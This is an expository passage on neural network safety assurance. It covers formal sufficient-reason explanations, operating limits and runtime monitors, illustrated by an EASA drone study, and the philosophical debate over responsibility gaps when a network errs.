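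### Explanations for images

A camera image has far more than 34 attributes, so researchers ask for a weaker guarantee. They hold the pixels in the explanation at their exact brightness and let each free pixel change by at most a small amount ε, rather than take any value. This makes the explanation depend on ε. In the warning network, if free readings can take any value, the explanation must include both readings. If they can move by at most 0.25, a = 0.6 is a sufficient reason by itself, and so is b = 0.8. If they can move by less than 0.2, the warning is certain without fixing either reading.

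The case of 0.25 also shows why the search is slow. Each reading can change by that much if the other stays fixed, but the warning disappears if both fall together, to a = 0.35 and b = 0.55. Software that checked each reading separately and then let both vary would produce a false explanation. The usual methods avoid this by using an exact verifier to test attributes in sequence, or in batches whose contents depend on a chosen order.

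*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once by accounting for their combined effect. It uses linear bounds on how far another label's score could rise above that of the label the network chose. Suppose the bound for the unchanged image is −1, and three pixels could raise it by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Freeing the first two raises the bound to −0.3, so the label cannot change. Freeing all three would raise it to 0.2, and the label would no longer be guaranteed, so the third pixel stays in the explanation for now. FAME then recalculates the bounds with the first two pixels free and only a limited number of the others allowed to vary, which often tightens them enough to free more pixels.

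Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at the aircraft maker Airbus, compared FAME with an earlier method, VERIX+, on networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs. They set ε to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. The table gives the average number of attributes in an explanation and the time taken to compute it on a machine with an Apple M2 Pro processor.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
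|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Its bounds are sometimes so loose that an explanation keeps pixels that don't matter. The final run of VERIX+ removes these pixels but takes more time. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a deeper network from the verification competition, and believe these are the first formal explanations for a network of that complexity.

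These explanations are much less informative than the rule for the warning network. For an average digit, the first network's label is certain to stay the same if 225 of the 784 pixels keep their exact brightness and the other 559 change only slightly. The explanations therefore cover only images close to the original, like other proofs about small changes to pixels. An engineer might still learn something from where the fixed pixels lie, for instance if many are in the background rather than on the sign.

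### Rules without proof

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, also explains a decision by ranges. In an example from Rocha Filho and colleagues, a classifier labels an iris as versicolor, and Anchors explains the decision by the rule that the sepals are at most 3.0 wide and the petals more than 1.5 long. Anchors estimates from samples how often inputs that fit such a rule get the same decision, so it needs neither access to the weights nor a verifier. The rules are short, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites studies in which explanations of this type helped people predict a model's output better than attributions did.

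Sampling can miss exceptions, however. For example, the warning network's rule "a at least 0.25 and b at least 0.7" is wrong only when the two readings add up to 1 or less, which is true of about one in 180 of the pairs it covers. A program that tried 100 random pairs fitting the rule would find no exception 57% of the time.

Rule extraction has a similar weakness. Engineers train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network's answers, then read the ranges off its branches. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that even a proof about the readable model may not hold for the network.

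Either kind of rule can be a good starting point if a verifier can handle the network. The verifier takes the rule as the precondition and the decision as the postcondition. For the rule above, it would return a counterexample such as a = 0.25 and b = 0.7. Raising the limit for a above 0.3 removes all the exceptions, and the verifier can then prove the corrected rule.

### How hard it is to find an exact explanation

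*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. All the models take only yes-or-no inputs. One is the perceptron, a single unit that outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
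|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k attributes? | polynomial time | NP-complete | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

For a perceptron, both questions are easy to answer. Suppose the weights are 4, 3 and 1, the threshold is 3.5, and all three inputs are yes, which gives a total of 8. We can test a set of inputs by switching all the others to no, the worst case, and adding up the remaining weights. The first input alone gives 4, which is above the threshold, so it is a sufficient reason. We can find the smallest sufficient reason for any perceptron by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and taking them from the top until the others can no longer change it.

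The second and third inputs together also give 4, and neither is enough alone, so they form another minimal sufficient reason. An algorithm that starts by trying to drop the first input would end up with this pair and never find the shorter explanation. Onestep and Twostep have the same limitation, because they start from a minimal set that may not be the smallest.

In a multilayer network, the worst case for one input can depend on all the others. A single counterexample shows that a set is not a sufficient reason, but confirming that it is one can take exponential time in the worst case, like other proofs about networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, because the software has to search the possible sets and also prove that the decision holds for every combination of inputs that fits the chosen set. Computer scientists believe this would remain hard even for a computer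 that could answer any NP-complete question in one step.

The hardness appears in networks with only a few layers, but it describes the worst network of a given size. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a finer analysis would be more informative about practice. The times for Onestep and FAME show that minimal explanations can be computed in practice for some real networks. Although people usually regard a decision tree as readable, every known method can also take exponential time to find the shortest explanation of one of its decisions.

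Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty remains for single decisions even if the set of attributes only has to make the decision likely, say with a probability of 95%, instead of certain. Fixing another attribute can lower this probability, whereas it can never weaken a guarantee of certainty, which is why one pass through the attributes is enough when certainty is required. For example, the warning network warns at a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. If both readings vary evenly between 0 and 1, it warns for a third of all pairs, but if a is fixed at 0.2, it warns for only a fifth. An algorithm that drops attributes one at a time may therefore stop too early, with a set that isn't minimal.

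Bassan and colleagues prove that finding even a minimal set of this kind for neural networks is NP-hard when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. They give polynomial-time algorithms for explanations that average over all decisions in the dataset. These could help a regulator who wants to know what a network generally relies on, but not a person who asks about one decision.

### What a range gives an investigator

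A proved range lets an investigator rule out some possible causes. In an example from Rocha Filho and colleagues, a classifier labels a patient diabetic, and Twostep's explanation is that her glucose is between 190.56 and 199 and her body mass index is between 34.45 and 67.10. Her insulin is recorded as 0, which may be a missing value. The explanation rules this out as a cause of the label, which would be the same for any insulin value in the permitted range.

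The investigator should first widen the range of the input in dispute. If the dispute is about drift in sensor b, widening b first gives the full range around its recorded value that would have led to a warning with a as recorded. In the injured worker's case, that range begins just above 0.533, so the true value of 0.5 lies outside it. A value outside a range doesn't always mean a different decision. For example, a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 lies outside the second rule but also produces a warning. The investigator therefore still has to run the network on the true readings.

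A sufficient reason is also harder to manipulate than SHAP. If changing one attribute alone would have altered the decision, that attribute must appear in every sufficient reason, because no set that leaves it free can guarantee the decision. The operator who hid sensor b by changing the network's output for a pair that never occurs could not keep it out of a sufficient reason. But the network may still use an attribute that is absent from one explanation. In the perceptron, the second and third inputs explain the decision without the first, which has the largest weight. If the first input were a forbidden factor such as race, an owner could truthfully present that explanation, and an auditor would have to ask for others.

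The guarantee, like any proof that a decision stays the same, holds whether or not the decision was right. It also doesn't show which training examples led to these limits. Somebody has to compare the range with records of real faults to find out whether b above 0.533 is a good reason to stop a machine.

The word "every" in the definition also includes inputs that can't occur. Suppose the two sensors' readings never differ by more than 0.3. Then b = 0.8 guarantees the warning on its own, because a must be at least 0.5. The explanation includes a only because of pairs that the machine never produces. The software can leave out such pairs and give a shorter explanation, but only if someone states which inputs can occur, and the guarantee fails if that statement is wrong.

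## Setting operating limits and detecting inputs outside them

A proof about a network holds only for the inputs chosen for it, and test results are weak evidence about conditions unlike those tested. The maker therefore has to declare the network's operating limits, which are the conditions it is designed for. During use, a separate program called a runtime monitor can check whether each input falls within the range where the network can be relied on. A medical device's stated use is also an operating limit. The dispute over where Tesla's Autopilot could be used is partly about whether a maker must enforce its limits as well as declare them.

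### From test evidence to declared limits

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), distinguishes the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system is meant to work, from the operational design domain, the conditions for which its machine-learning part is designed. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) applied the distinction to a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network on board searched camera images for people on the landing site, so that the aircraft could abort the landing if the network found any.

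| Quantity | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network | Test flights outside the network's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | tilted 45° forward or backward |

Each quantity is on the list because it changes the image the network receives. A person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels, speed blurs the image, and a tilted camera shows people from an unfamiliar angle. Torens and colleagues also restricted the flights to one airfield, where the background was fairly uniform.

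EASA asks makers to include sensor attributes, such as a camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes. Makers have to define some conditions, such as the weather or the season, in words because no single number describes them. They then set a range for each attribute, and one range may depend on another. For instance, a drone might need a lower speed limit near the ground, where the scene moves through the picture faster.

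Next, the maker collects data that match these limits and checks that they are complete and representative. EASA highlights edge cases, where an attribute has a rare or extreme value, and corner cases, where several attributes do so at once. It also mentions combinations of values that can't occur, and inliers, which are wrong values that lie among normal ones. Where data are missing, the maker can collect more, alter existing images or generate synthetic ones. Experts on both the aircraft system and the network should review the ranges and the dependencies between them.

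Test results should determine where a range ends. Suppose the network has to find at least 90% of people. In tests it finds 192 of 200 (96%) between 45 and 50 m and 170 of 200 (85%) between 50 and 55 m. The maker can set the limit at 50 m, because the first rate is comfortably above the requirement and the second is below it. If the tests had included only 20 people between 45 and 50 m and the network had found 19, the measured rate would be 95%, but the true rate could easily be below 90%. Torens and colleagues set their limits less formally, using the available training data and engineering judgement.

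EASA's guidance isn't yet law. EASA proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026), and AIN reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 (*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance sets high-level objectives but gives makers limited help with turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for a network.

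The idea of an operational design domain came from road vehicles. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including place, time of day and road type. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them, while at Level 4 the system must reach a safe condition by itself. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) reports that makers of road vehicles usually develop their limits from scenarios, whereas its own method starts from the data. A list of ranges doesn't combine attributes the way a scenario does, such as a car cutting in on a wet motorway, and this causes two problems.

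### Why separate ranges mislead

Suppose a network's inputs have 100 independent attributes, and its maker sets each range to include the central 99% of normal values. If an input must fall within every range to pass, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of normal inputs would pass. To let 99% of them pass, each range would have to include about 99.99% of normal values, and the maker would need tens of thousands of records to estimate where such a range ends. Real attributes often rise and fall together, so fewer normal inputs are rejected, but separate ranges don't capture these important relationships.

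The other problem is that a box made of ranges also admits combinations of values that the maker never tested. If the data fill a circle, they take up 79% of the smallest square around it. In three dimensions, a ball fills 52% of the cube around it. In ten dimensions, it fills only 0.25%, and nearly all the rest of the box is in the corners, where several attributes are far from their usual values at once. A network could receive an input there that has every attribute in range but is far from any training example.

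Collecting data for every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten ranges, each divided only into low, middle and high, make 59,049 combinations. EASA's dependent ranges help by excluding combinations that can't occur or that the maker doesn't want to support, but somebody has to know about each dependency to write it down.

A proof can cover a corner without any data, but the maker still needs evidence that the network's answer there is right.

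### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitor compares each attribute with its declared range. Torens and colleagues tested this on twelve flights, six of which broke at least one of the network's limits. They used mannequins instead of people and labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins. Across all the images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images taken within the limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct.

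The limits clearly excluded many images that the network handled badly. But most of the flights outside the limits were far outside them, such as at 80 m when the limit was 50 m, so the results don't show whether 50 m was the right limit. Even within the limits, the network missed about one mannequin in eight. Torens and colleagues point out that a drone can hover and look several times before landing. Repeated looks help less than they seem to, because a network that misses a person in one frame will often miss the same person in the next.

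On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of adhesive tape over the lens to blur the picture. Altitude, speed and camera angle were all within their limits, so checks on those three would have noticed nothing. The researchers therefore also calculated four properties of each image:

- Brightness is the average grey value.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey values are, and stands in for contrast.
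- The edge value is the share of the picture where the grey value changes sharply.

The first three were much the same with and without the tape. The edge value was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between the two would have caught every taped image with no false alarms. But this was only one fault, which the researchers had created themselves, and the result doesn't predict how well the monitor would detect a fault that nobody had anticipated.

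Other monitors measure how far an input is from the training data as a whole. Torens and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how attributes vary together. Let u and v be two attributes, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let r be the correlation between them. The distance d is then given by

d² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the warning network's two readings each average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.9. The distance is 1.5 for a = 0.8 and b = 0.8, and 6.7 for a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Separate range checks would treat these pairs alike because every reading is 0.3 from its average, but sensors that normally agree would hardly ever produce the second pair.

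The monitor needs a cutoff. In the injured worker's case, a = 0.6 and the drifted b = 0.8 give a distance of 2.46. If the readings follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 3.03 passes 99% of normal pairs but misses the drift. A cutoff of 2.45 just catches it but rejects one normal pair in twenty. Torens and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their drone. A stricter cutoff improves the results on the remaining images, but it removes more images, so detections are available less often.

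The formula works well only if the data form a single oval cloud. If a machine has a slow and a fast setting, the average may lie in an empty region between two clusters, and the monitor would treat an input there as normal. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples avoids this problem. But shifting an image sideways by a few pixels can change more pixel values than adding a pedestrian, so engineers usually compare summaries of the images or the activations inside the network instead of raw pixels.

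A monitor can also record activation patterns, meaning which units of a layer are on or off for each training example. During use, it raises an alarm if a pattern differs too much from every recorded one. A large network has so many possible patterns that many normal inputs produce a new one, so the designer has to decide how many units may differ. The small warning network, by contrast, has only four patterns, so a faulty input can produce one that was already recorded. When a is 0.6, the drift from a true reading of 0.5 to 0.8 turns the second unit off, but that unit is also off for half of all normal pairs, so the monitor raises no alarm.

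### Networks that decline to answer

Some classifiers can output "don't know" and pass the case to a person. *WisdomNet* (Tran and Aygun, 2026) quotes a standard rule for when to do this. If an error has a loss of 1 and passing the case on has a loss of λ, the classifier should answer only when the probability of its most probable category exceeds 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 90%.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, but they often aren't for inputs far from the training data. If sensor b failed and reported 10 instead of a number between 0 and 1, the warning network's score at a = 0.6 would be 9.6, while its highest score for possible readings is 1. Anyone who treated the score as a measure of confidence would trust this warning more than any earlier one, although a simple range check would have rejected the input.

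Tran and Aygun instead train the network to recognise doubtful cases. They take a trained network, add an output unit that means "reject", and continue training on only the examples the original network got wrong. They report that this reduced the error rate to 0%, with around 10% of cases rejected. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 scans would need doctors to read about 1,000 of them.

A network that makes no errors in 1,000 answered cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.3%. The added unit has also learned from hard examples of familiar kinds of input, which gives no assurance about inputs unlike any in the training data.

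Declining is also only useful if somebody is ready to take over. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for inputs that a person would recognise at once but about which a network is uncertain. They give the example of a car that hands control back in such a situation. The driver sees an easy road, assumes that the car can manage, and has stopped paying attention. Reporting the uncertainty was right, but the driver isn't ready to act on it.

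### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good detection rates can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose 1% of inputs are outside the limits, and the monitor catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm for 5% of normal inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Within the limits | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
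| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the monitor would have to reduce its false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% without missing more of the inputs that are outside the limits. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, because only 5 of the 9,410 inputs that pass are outside the limits.

These percentages apply to each input, and the drone's network could process up to 15 images a second. At that rate, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 45 false alarms a minute. Waiting for several alarms in a row would delay the response to a real problem, and false alarms could still get through because successive images are so similar that one false alarm is often followed by another. Torens and colleagues propose showing the pilot a warning light and the number of affected images in the last 30 seconds, so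 that the pilot can judge whether the problem is persistent.

The table implies that an alarm before an accident is weak evidence that the network was outside its limits. Ignoring the alarm may have been reasonable if most earlier alarms were false, but an investigator needs records of those alarms to judge that. EASA's guidance requires makers to plan for recording such data.

### What no monitor can detect

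Better design can reduce both kinds of error only up to a point. Suppose a working sensor gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a failing one gives readings spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A monitor that raises an alarm above 1 never gives a false alarm, but it misses half of the failures because their readings fall within the normal range. To catch 95% of the failures, the monitor must also raise an alarm for most readings between 0.5 and 1, and its false-alarm rate rises to 45%. No monitor that uses one reading at a time can do better, however much data or computing power its maker has. In general, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate only to the extent that the two sets of readings don't overlap.

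In this example the maker knows what a failing sensor does. Usually nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and without such a list there is no general detection rate to measure. Every useful monitor accepts some inputs, and the next unfamiliar situation may produce one of those. A detection rate of 95% therefore applies only to the anomalies in the test. For example, a monitor that checked only brightness, saturation and entropy would have missed the tape over the drone's lens. The edge value caught it, but might not change if a person on the landing site wore clothes the colour of concrete.

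Another source may supply some of the missing information. The monitor in the worker's case couldn't determine from one reading of 0.8 whether sensor b had drifted, but a separate sensor measuring the same quantity would have shown 0.5. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design of this kind, in which a second channel checks the main one and can switch the machine to a safe state by itself. The second channel should be as independent of the main one as possible, because identical channels are likely to fail in the same way under the same conditions. For example, if both channels rely on sensor b, its drift will affect both.

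### When false alarms are affordable

Engineers can reply that a monitor doesn't have to be right very often if the response to an alarm is harmless. With the figures in the table, there are about 5.2 false alarms for every correct one. Acting on every alarm is therefore worthwhile if a correct alarm prevents, on average, more than 5.2 times the harm that a false alarm causes. If an alarm only keeps a parked machine from starting until someone has looked at it, a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes, and even a monitor that is right in 16% of its alarms may be well worth having.

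This reply depends on there being a safe state to switch to. Klüver and colleagues note that stopping all movement is probably safe for a machine in a factory but may not be for a flying aircraft, a moving car or a pacemaker. Stopping can cause harm in a factory too, as it did when the emergency stop injured the worker.

According to the drone study, an air taxi could instead hover and look again, fly to another landing site, or ask a pilot for help. Each option works only a limited number of times. A false alarm is harmless while the battery is full and another site is free, but dangerous when neither is true. Torens and colleagues add that an attacker could cause false detections of people, perhaps at several sites at once, to stop aircraft from landing.

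Designers also have to decide when the network may take over again after an alarm. Control may switch back and forth several times in a few seconds if the network returns as soon as one image looks normal, but if it never returns, a single false alarm ends its use for the whole flight. Torens and colleagues suggest warning levels before the limit, which would give the pilot time to prepare. They haven't tested how well this works, because their monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot.

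Their fallback is a human pilot who can see the camera image. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its guidance, which extends to operations where the human user may be remote or absent. An aircraft without a pilot needs another automatic system to take over, and that system has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm. Its maker will also need evidence for those conditions, for which data are hardest to collect.

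## Whether anyone is to blame for an error that no one can explain

Suppose the warning network were too large for anyone to understand, and the investigation of the worker's injury found that the sensors were accurate, the technician had done her job and the readings were within operating limits. The machine was sound, but the network issued a warning, and nobody can explain why. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap if someone still seems to deserve blame but no person meets the conditions for it.

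A person is usually to blame for a harm only if she meets two conditions. She must have controlled the actions that caused it (the control condition) and been in a position to know what she was doing (the knowledge condition) (Blog of the APA, 2023). A driver whose brakes fail without warning doesn't meet the control condition. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle doesn't meet the knowledge condition, but a nurse who never looked at a correct label does, because she could have known. The dispute over opaque networks is largely about how much a person has to be in a position to know.

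### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term. He starts from ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control over it and passes responsibility to her from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias then argues as follows:

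1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose between different actions on the basis of them.
2. The maker of a learning machine lacks this control. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so the maker can only test it from outside. If the machine goes on learning during use, its behaviour also changes after the tests.
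3. The operator often lacks control too, because the machine has information that she doesn't have or works faster than she can.
4. For a growing class of harms, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
5. Society can't do without such machines, so moral practice and the law have to find some way of dealing with the gap.

One of his examples is a group of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but not that this passenger won't have to wait. It can't remove all such errors either, because the lifts learn by making them.

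Matthias's argument depends largely on machines learning during use. The warning network stopped learning before the factory installed it, so it still follows the rule that its makers tested. Matthias also wrote before anyone had built verifiers such as Reluplex, which can prove some facts about what a network will do, so outside testing is no longer the only way to find out. His premise that makers can't predict a machine's behaviour is still plausible for large networks, where verifiers often don't finish a proof, but it can be false for a small network with fixed weights.

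### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a stronger conclusion, that armies may not use certain weapons at all. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. His first premise is that a war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. Without that, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives can't learn who killed a soldier or why. He then considers who might be responsible:

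- The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders don't determine what it does, and it would be unfair to blame the officer for its choices.
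- The machine can't be responsible unless people can punish it. Punishment requires suffering of a kind that others would take seriously, and no weapon in existence or in planning can suffer in that way.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too young to be responsible for what they do.

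Sparrow's case differs from an unexplained error because he stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error and had reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A network that mistakes a tractor for a tank doesn't choose to attack a tractor. Sparrow concedes that weapons that are merely unpredictable may be similar enough to long-range artillery, and an officer who orders artillery fire remains responsible when shells land in the wrong place. His argument therefore doesn't show that nobody is to blame for a misclassification that nobody can explain.

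### Foreseeing errors without explaining them

People can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. In its tests, the warning network gave 90 false alarms in 10,000 cases. Suppose the factory runs 10,000 checks a year with the same error rate, each false alarm triggers an emergency stop, and one stop in 200 injures somebody. Over five years there will be about 450 false alarms, and the probability that at least one of them injures a worker is 1 − 0.995⁴⁵⁰, or about 90%. The factory owner can therefore know that an injury is likely, even though she can't know which alarm will cause it or why the network will give that alarm.

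Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He writes that a 97% rate of lifts working within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. He is right that the rate doesn't make anyone responsible for one particular error. But a drunk driver who doesn't know which pedestrian she will hit is still to blame for driving, because she knew about the risk. Matthias comes close to admitting this in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, although he calls that a different point.

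If a factory owner connects a neural network to a machine's emergency stop and a sudden stop hurts someone, she deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable. We can judge that without understanding any of the network's outputs. If a slower stop would have protected the machine almost as well without hurting anyone, she was wrong to connect the network to the emergency stop.

The makers may also have tested too little. A network with the same rate of false alarms would give none in 100 test cases about 40% of the time, so a clean result from 100 cases would have been a poor reason to promise that false alarms are rare. A drone operator who relies on a network at 80 m when its declared limit is 50 m also knows that the test results don't apply there.

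This reply holds only to the extent that testing can reveal failures. A network may fail under seemingly ordinary conditions in a way that careful makers didn't anticipate, and then nobody could have known enough to be blamed. It is harder to say whether this is a responsibility gap or just an accident. Matthias himself accepts that when a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that make such deaths typical.

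Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, or designers, manufacturers, regulators and others deserve indirect blame for it. They think the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Their view fits the factory case well. If the owner had good reasons to accept the risk, the worker has suffered a serious injury but not necessarily a wrong for which someone is to blame. The worker may still have a strong claim to compensation, because the factory benefits from the network, and the law can grant compensation without finding anyone at fault.

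### When each person knows only part

The calculation for the factory assumes one owner who has all the facts, but in practice the facts are usually divided among several people. *When something goes wrong* (Berber and Srećković, 2023) describes obstacles at each step of assigning responsibility. Somebody has to notice that a decision was wrong, but automated systems make too many decisions for people to review. They then have to find out whether the fault lay in the model or in its training data, which outsiders can't easily do if the owner keeps the software secret. It may also be unclear whether anyone could have predicted the error, and which of the many people involved should have done so.

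They overstate some of these obstacles. For example, they argue that many models are unpredictable because the same input can produce different outputs. But one of their examples involves engineers retraining a model on the same data in a different order, which can produce a different model. Once trained, an ordinary classifier gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding differences.

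Divided knowledge is a more serious obstacle. Berber and Srećković describe a "two-way nescience": developers often know little about the field where people will use their model, and the users know little about the model. In the original accident, perhaps only the developer knew that the network relied heavily on sensor b, and only the technician knew that this type of sensor drifts. In that case, neither could have foreseen the injury alone, although together they knew enough to prevent it.

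If anyone is to blame for an error that no one can explain, it is probably the person who should have made sure that those involved shared what they knew. Often nobody has that job. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, proposes assigning such jobs in advance, using diagrams that record who is responsible for each decision, action or omission. The diagrams would become part of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. If a diagram shows that nobody is responsible for telling technicians which sensors matter most, managers can give someone that job before an accident happens. The paper applies the method to a past accident and a planned medical system, which shows how it works but not whether it prevents harm.

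They also prefer to ask who is answerable, meaning who owes a justification, rather than who is to blame. Whether that person deserves blame depends on the reasons she gives. A developer who can't explain why the network gave a warning can still answer for it in this sense, by explaining why she chose a network, how she tested it and what she told the factory.

### Denying, accepting and welcoming the gap

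Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts replies to the responsibility gap into three groups: some people doubt that it exists, some accept it without much concern, and some consider it a real problem. People in the same group can have quite different reasons.

Kiener (2025), for instance, denies the gap by arguing that there is an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This is plausible for the factory, where the owner, the developer and the technician all contributed. But a serious injury can result from several small oversights, none of which deserves more than mild criticism. Many people would then be responsible, but none would deserve blame in proportion to the injury.

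Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. People can develop new ways of demanding answers and repairs after an accident. But it would be unjust if this flexibility meant blaming someone who had neither control nor knowledge, and blame was made conditional on control and knowledge to avoid that injustice.

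According to Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but doesn't think that they have to be a problem. Champagne replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody, because calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that it ought to be filled. This is mostly an objection to the word "gap". If Königs called the same situation an unattributed harm, Champagne would still have to show what is bad about it.

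John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* by arguing that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only available bed, every option sacrifices something morally important, and the person who decides has to live with that. Delegating the choice to a machine can spare her that burden. This is a reason to accept a gap only where no option is clearly right. When a network stops a sound machine, there was a right answer, so Danaher's argument gives the injured worker little reason to accept that nobody is to blame.

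### Blaming the operator

When nobody knows who is at fault, the person nearest to the machine is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator can similarly absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation. Elish used the histories of particular accidents, which can show how this happens but not how often. Ryan and colleagues use a related term, "liability sink", for operators who take the blame for outputs that they didn't create and may not understand well enough to correct.

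Suppose the factory's operator has to decide whether to stop the machine each time the network issues a warning. If the figures from the tests hold, about 69% of the warnings are false. If she obeys a false warning, she may injure someone, and if she ignores a correct one, the machine may fail. If her screen shows only the word "warning" and she has two seconds to react, she can't tell whether the warning is correct, so she doesn't meet the knowledge condition even though she can stop the machine.

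It would be fairer to blame the operator if she knew which kinds of warning were unreliable and had the time and means, such as a second gauge, to check them independently of the network. She would also need permission to overrule the network without being punished. These conditions depend on choices other people made when they designed the machine and her job, so an investigation that examines only the operator may miss the people with the most control.

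The same problem arises when a person formally makes the decision. Sparrow describes software that interprets a fighter aircraft's radar and shows the pilot each object as an icon marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on information that she often can't check in time. Sparrow expects human supervision to become rarer as the pace of combat increases.

Matthias adds that if an expert could check every output, nobody would need the machine. That is true, but an expert can instead check a sample of outputs, or only the cases that a monitor flags, and leave most of the work to the machine.

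Because a person's presence alone guarantees so little, many philosophers ask for meaningful human control, which they usually define by two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons for and against an action. In the factory, the chance that a worker has a hand in the machine is a strong reason against a sudden stop. If neither the network nor the stop mechanism takes that chance into account, the system fails this condition, however attentive the operator is. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

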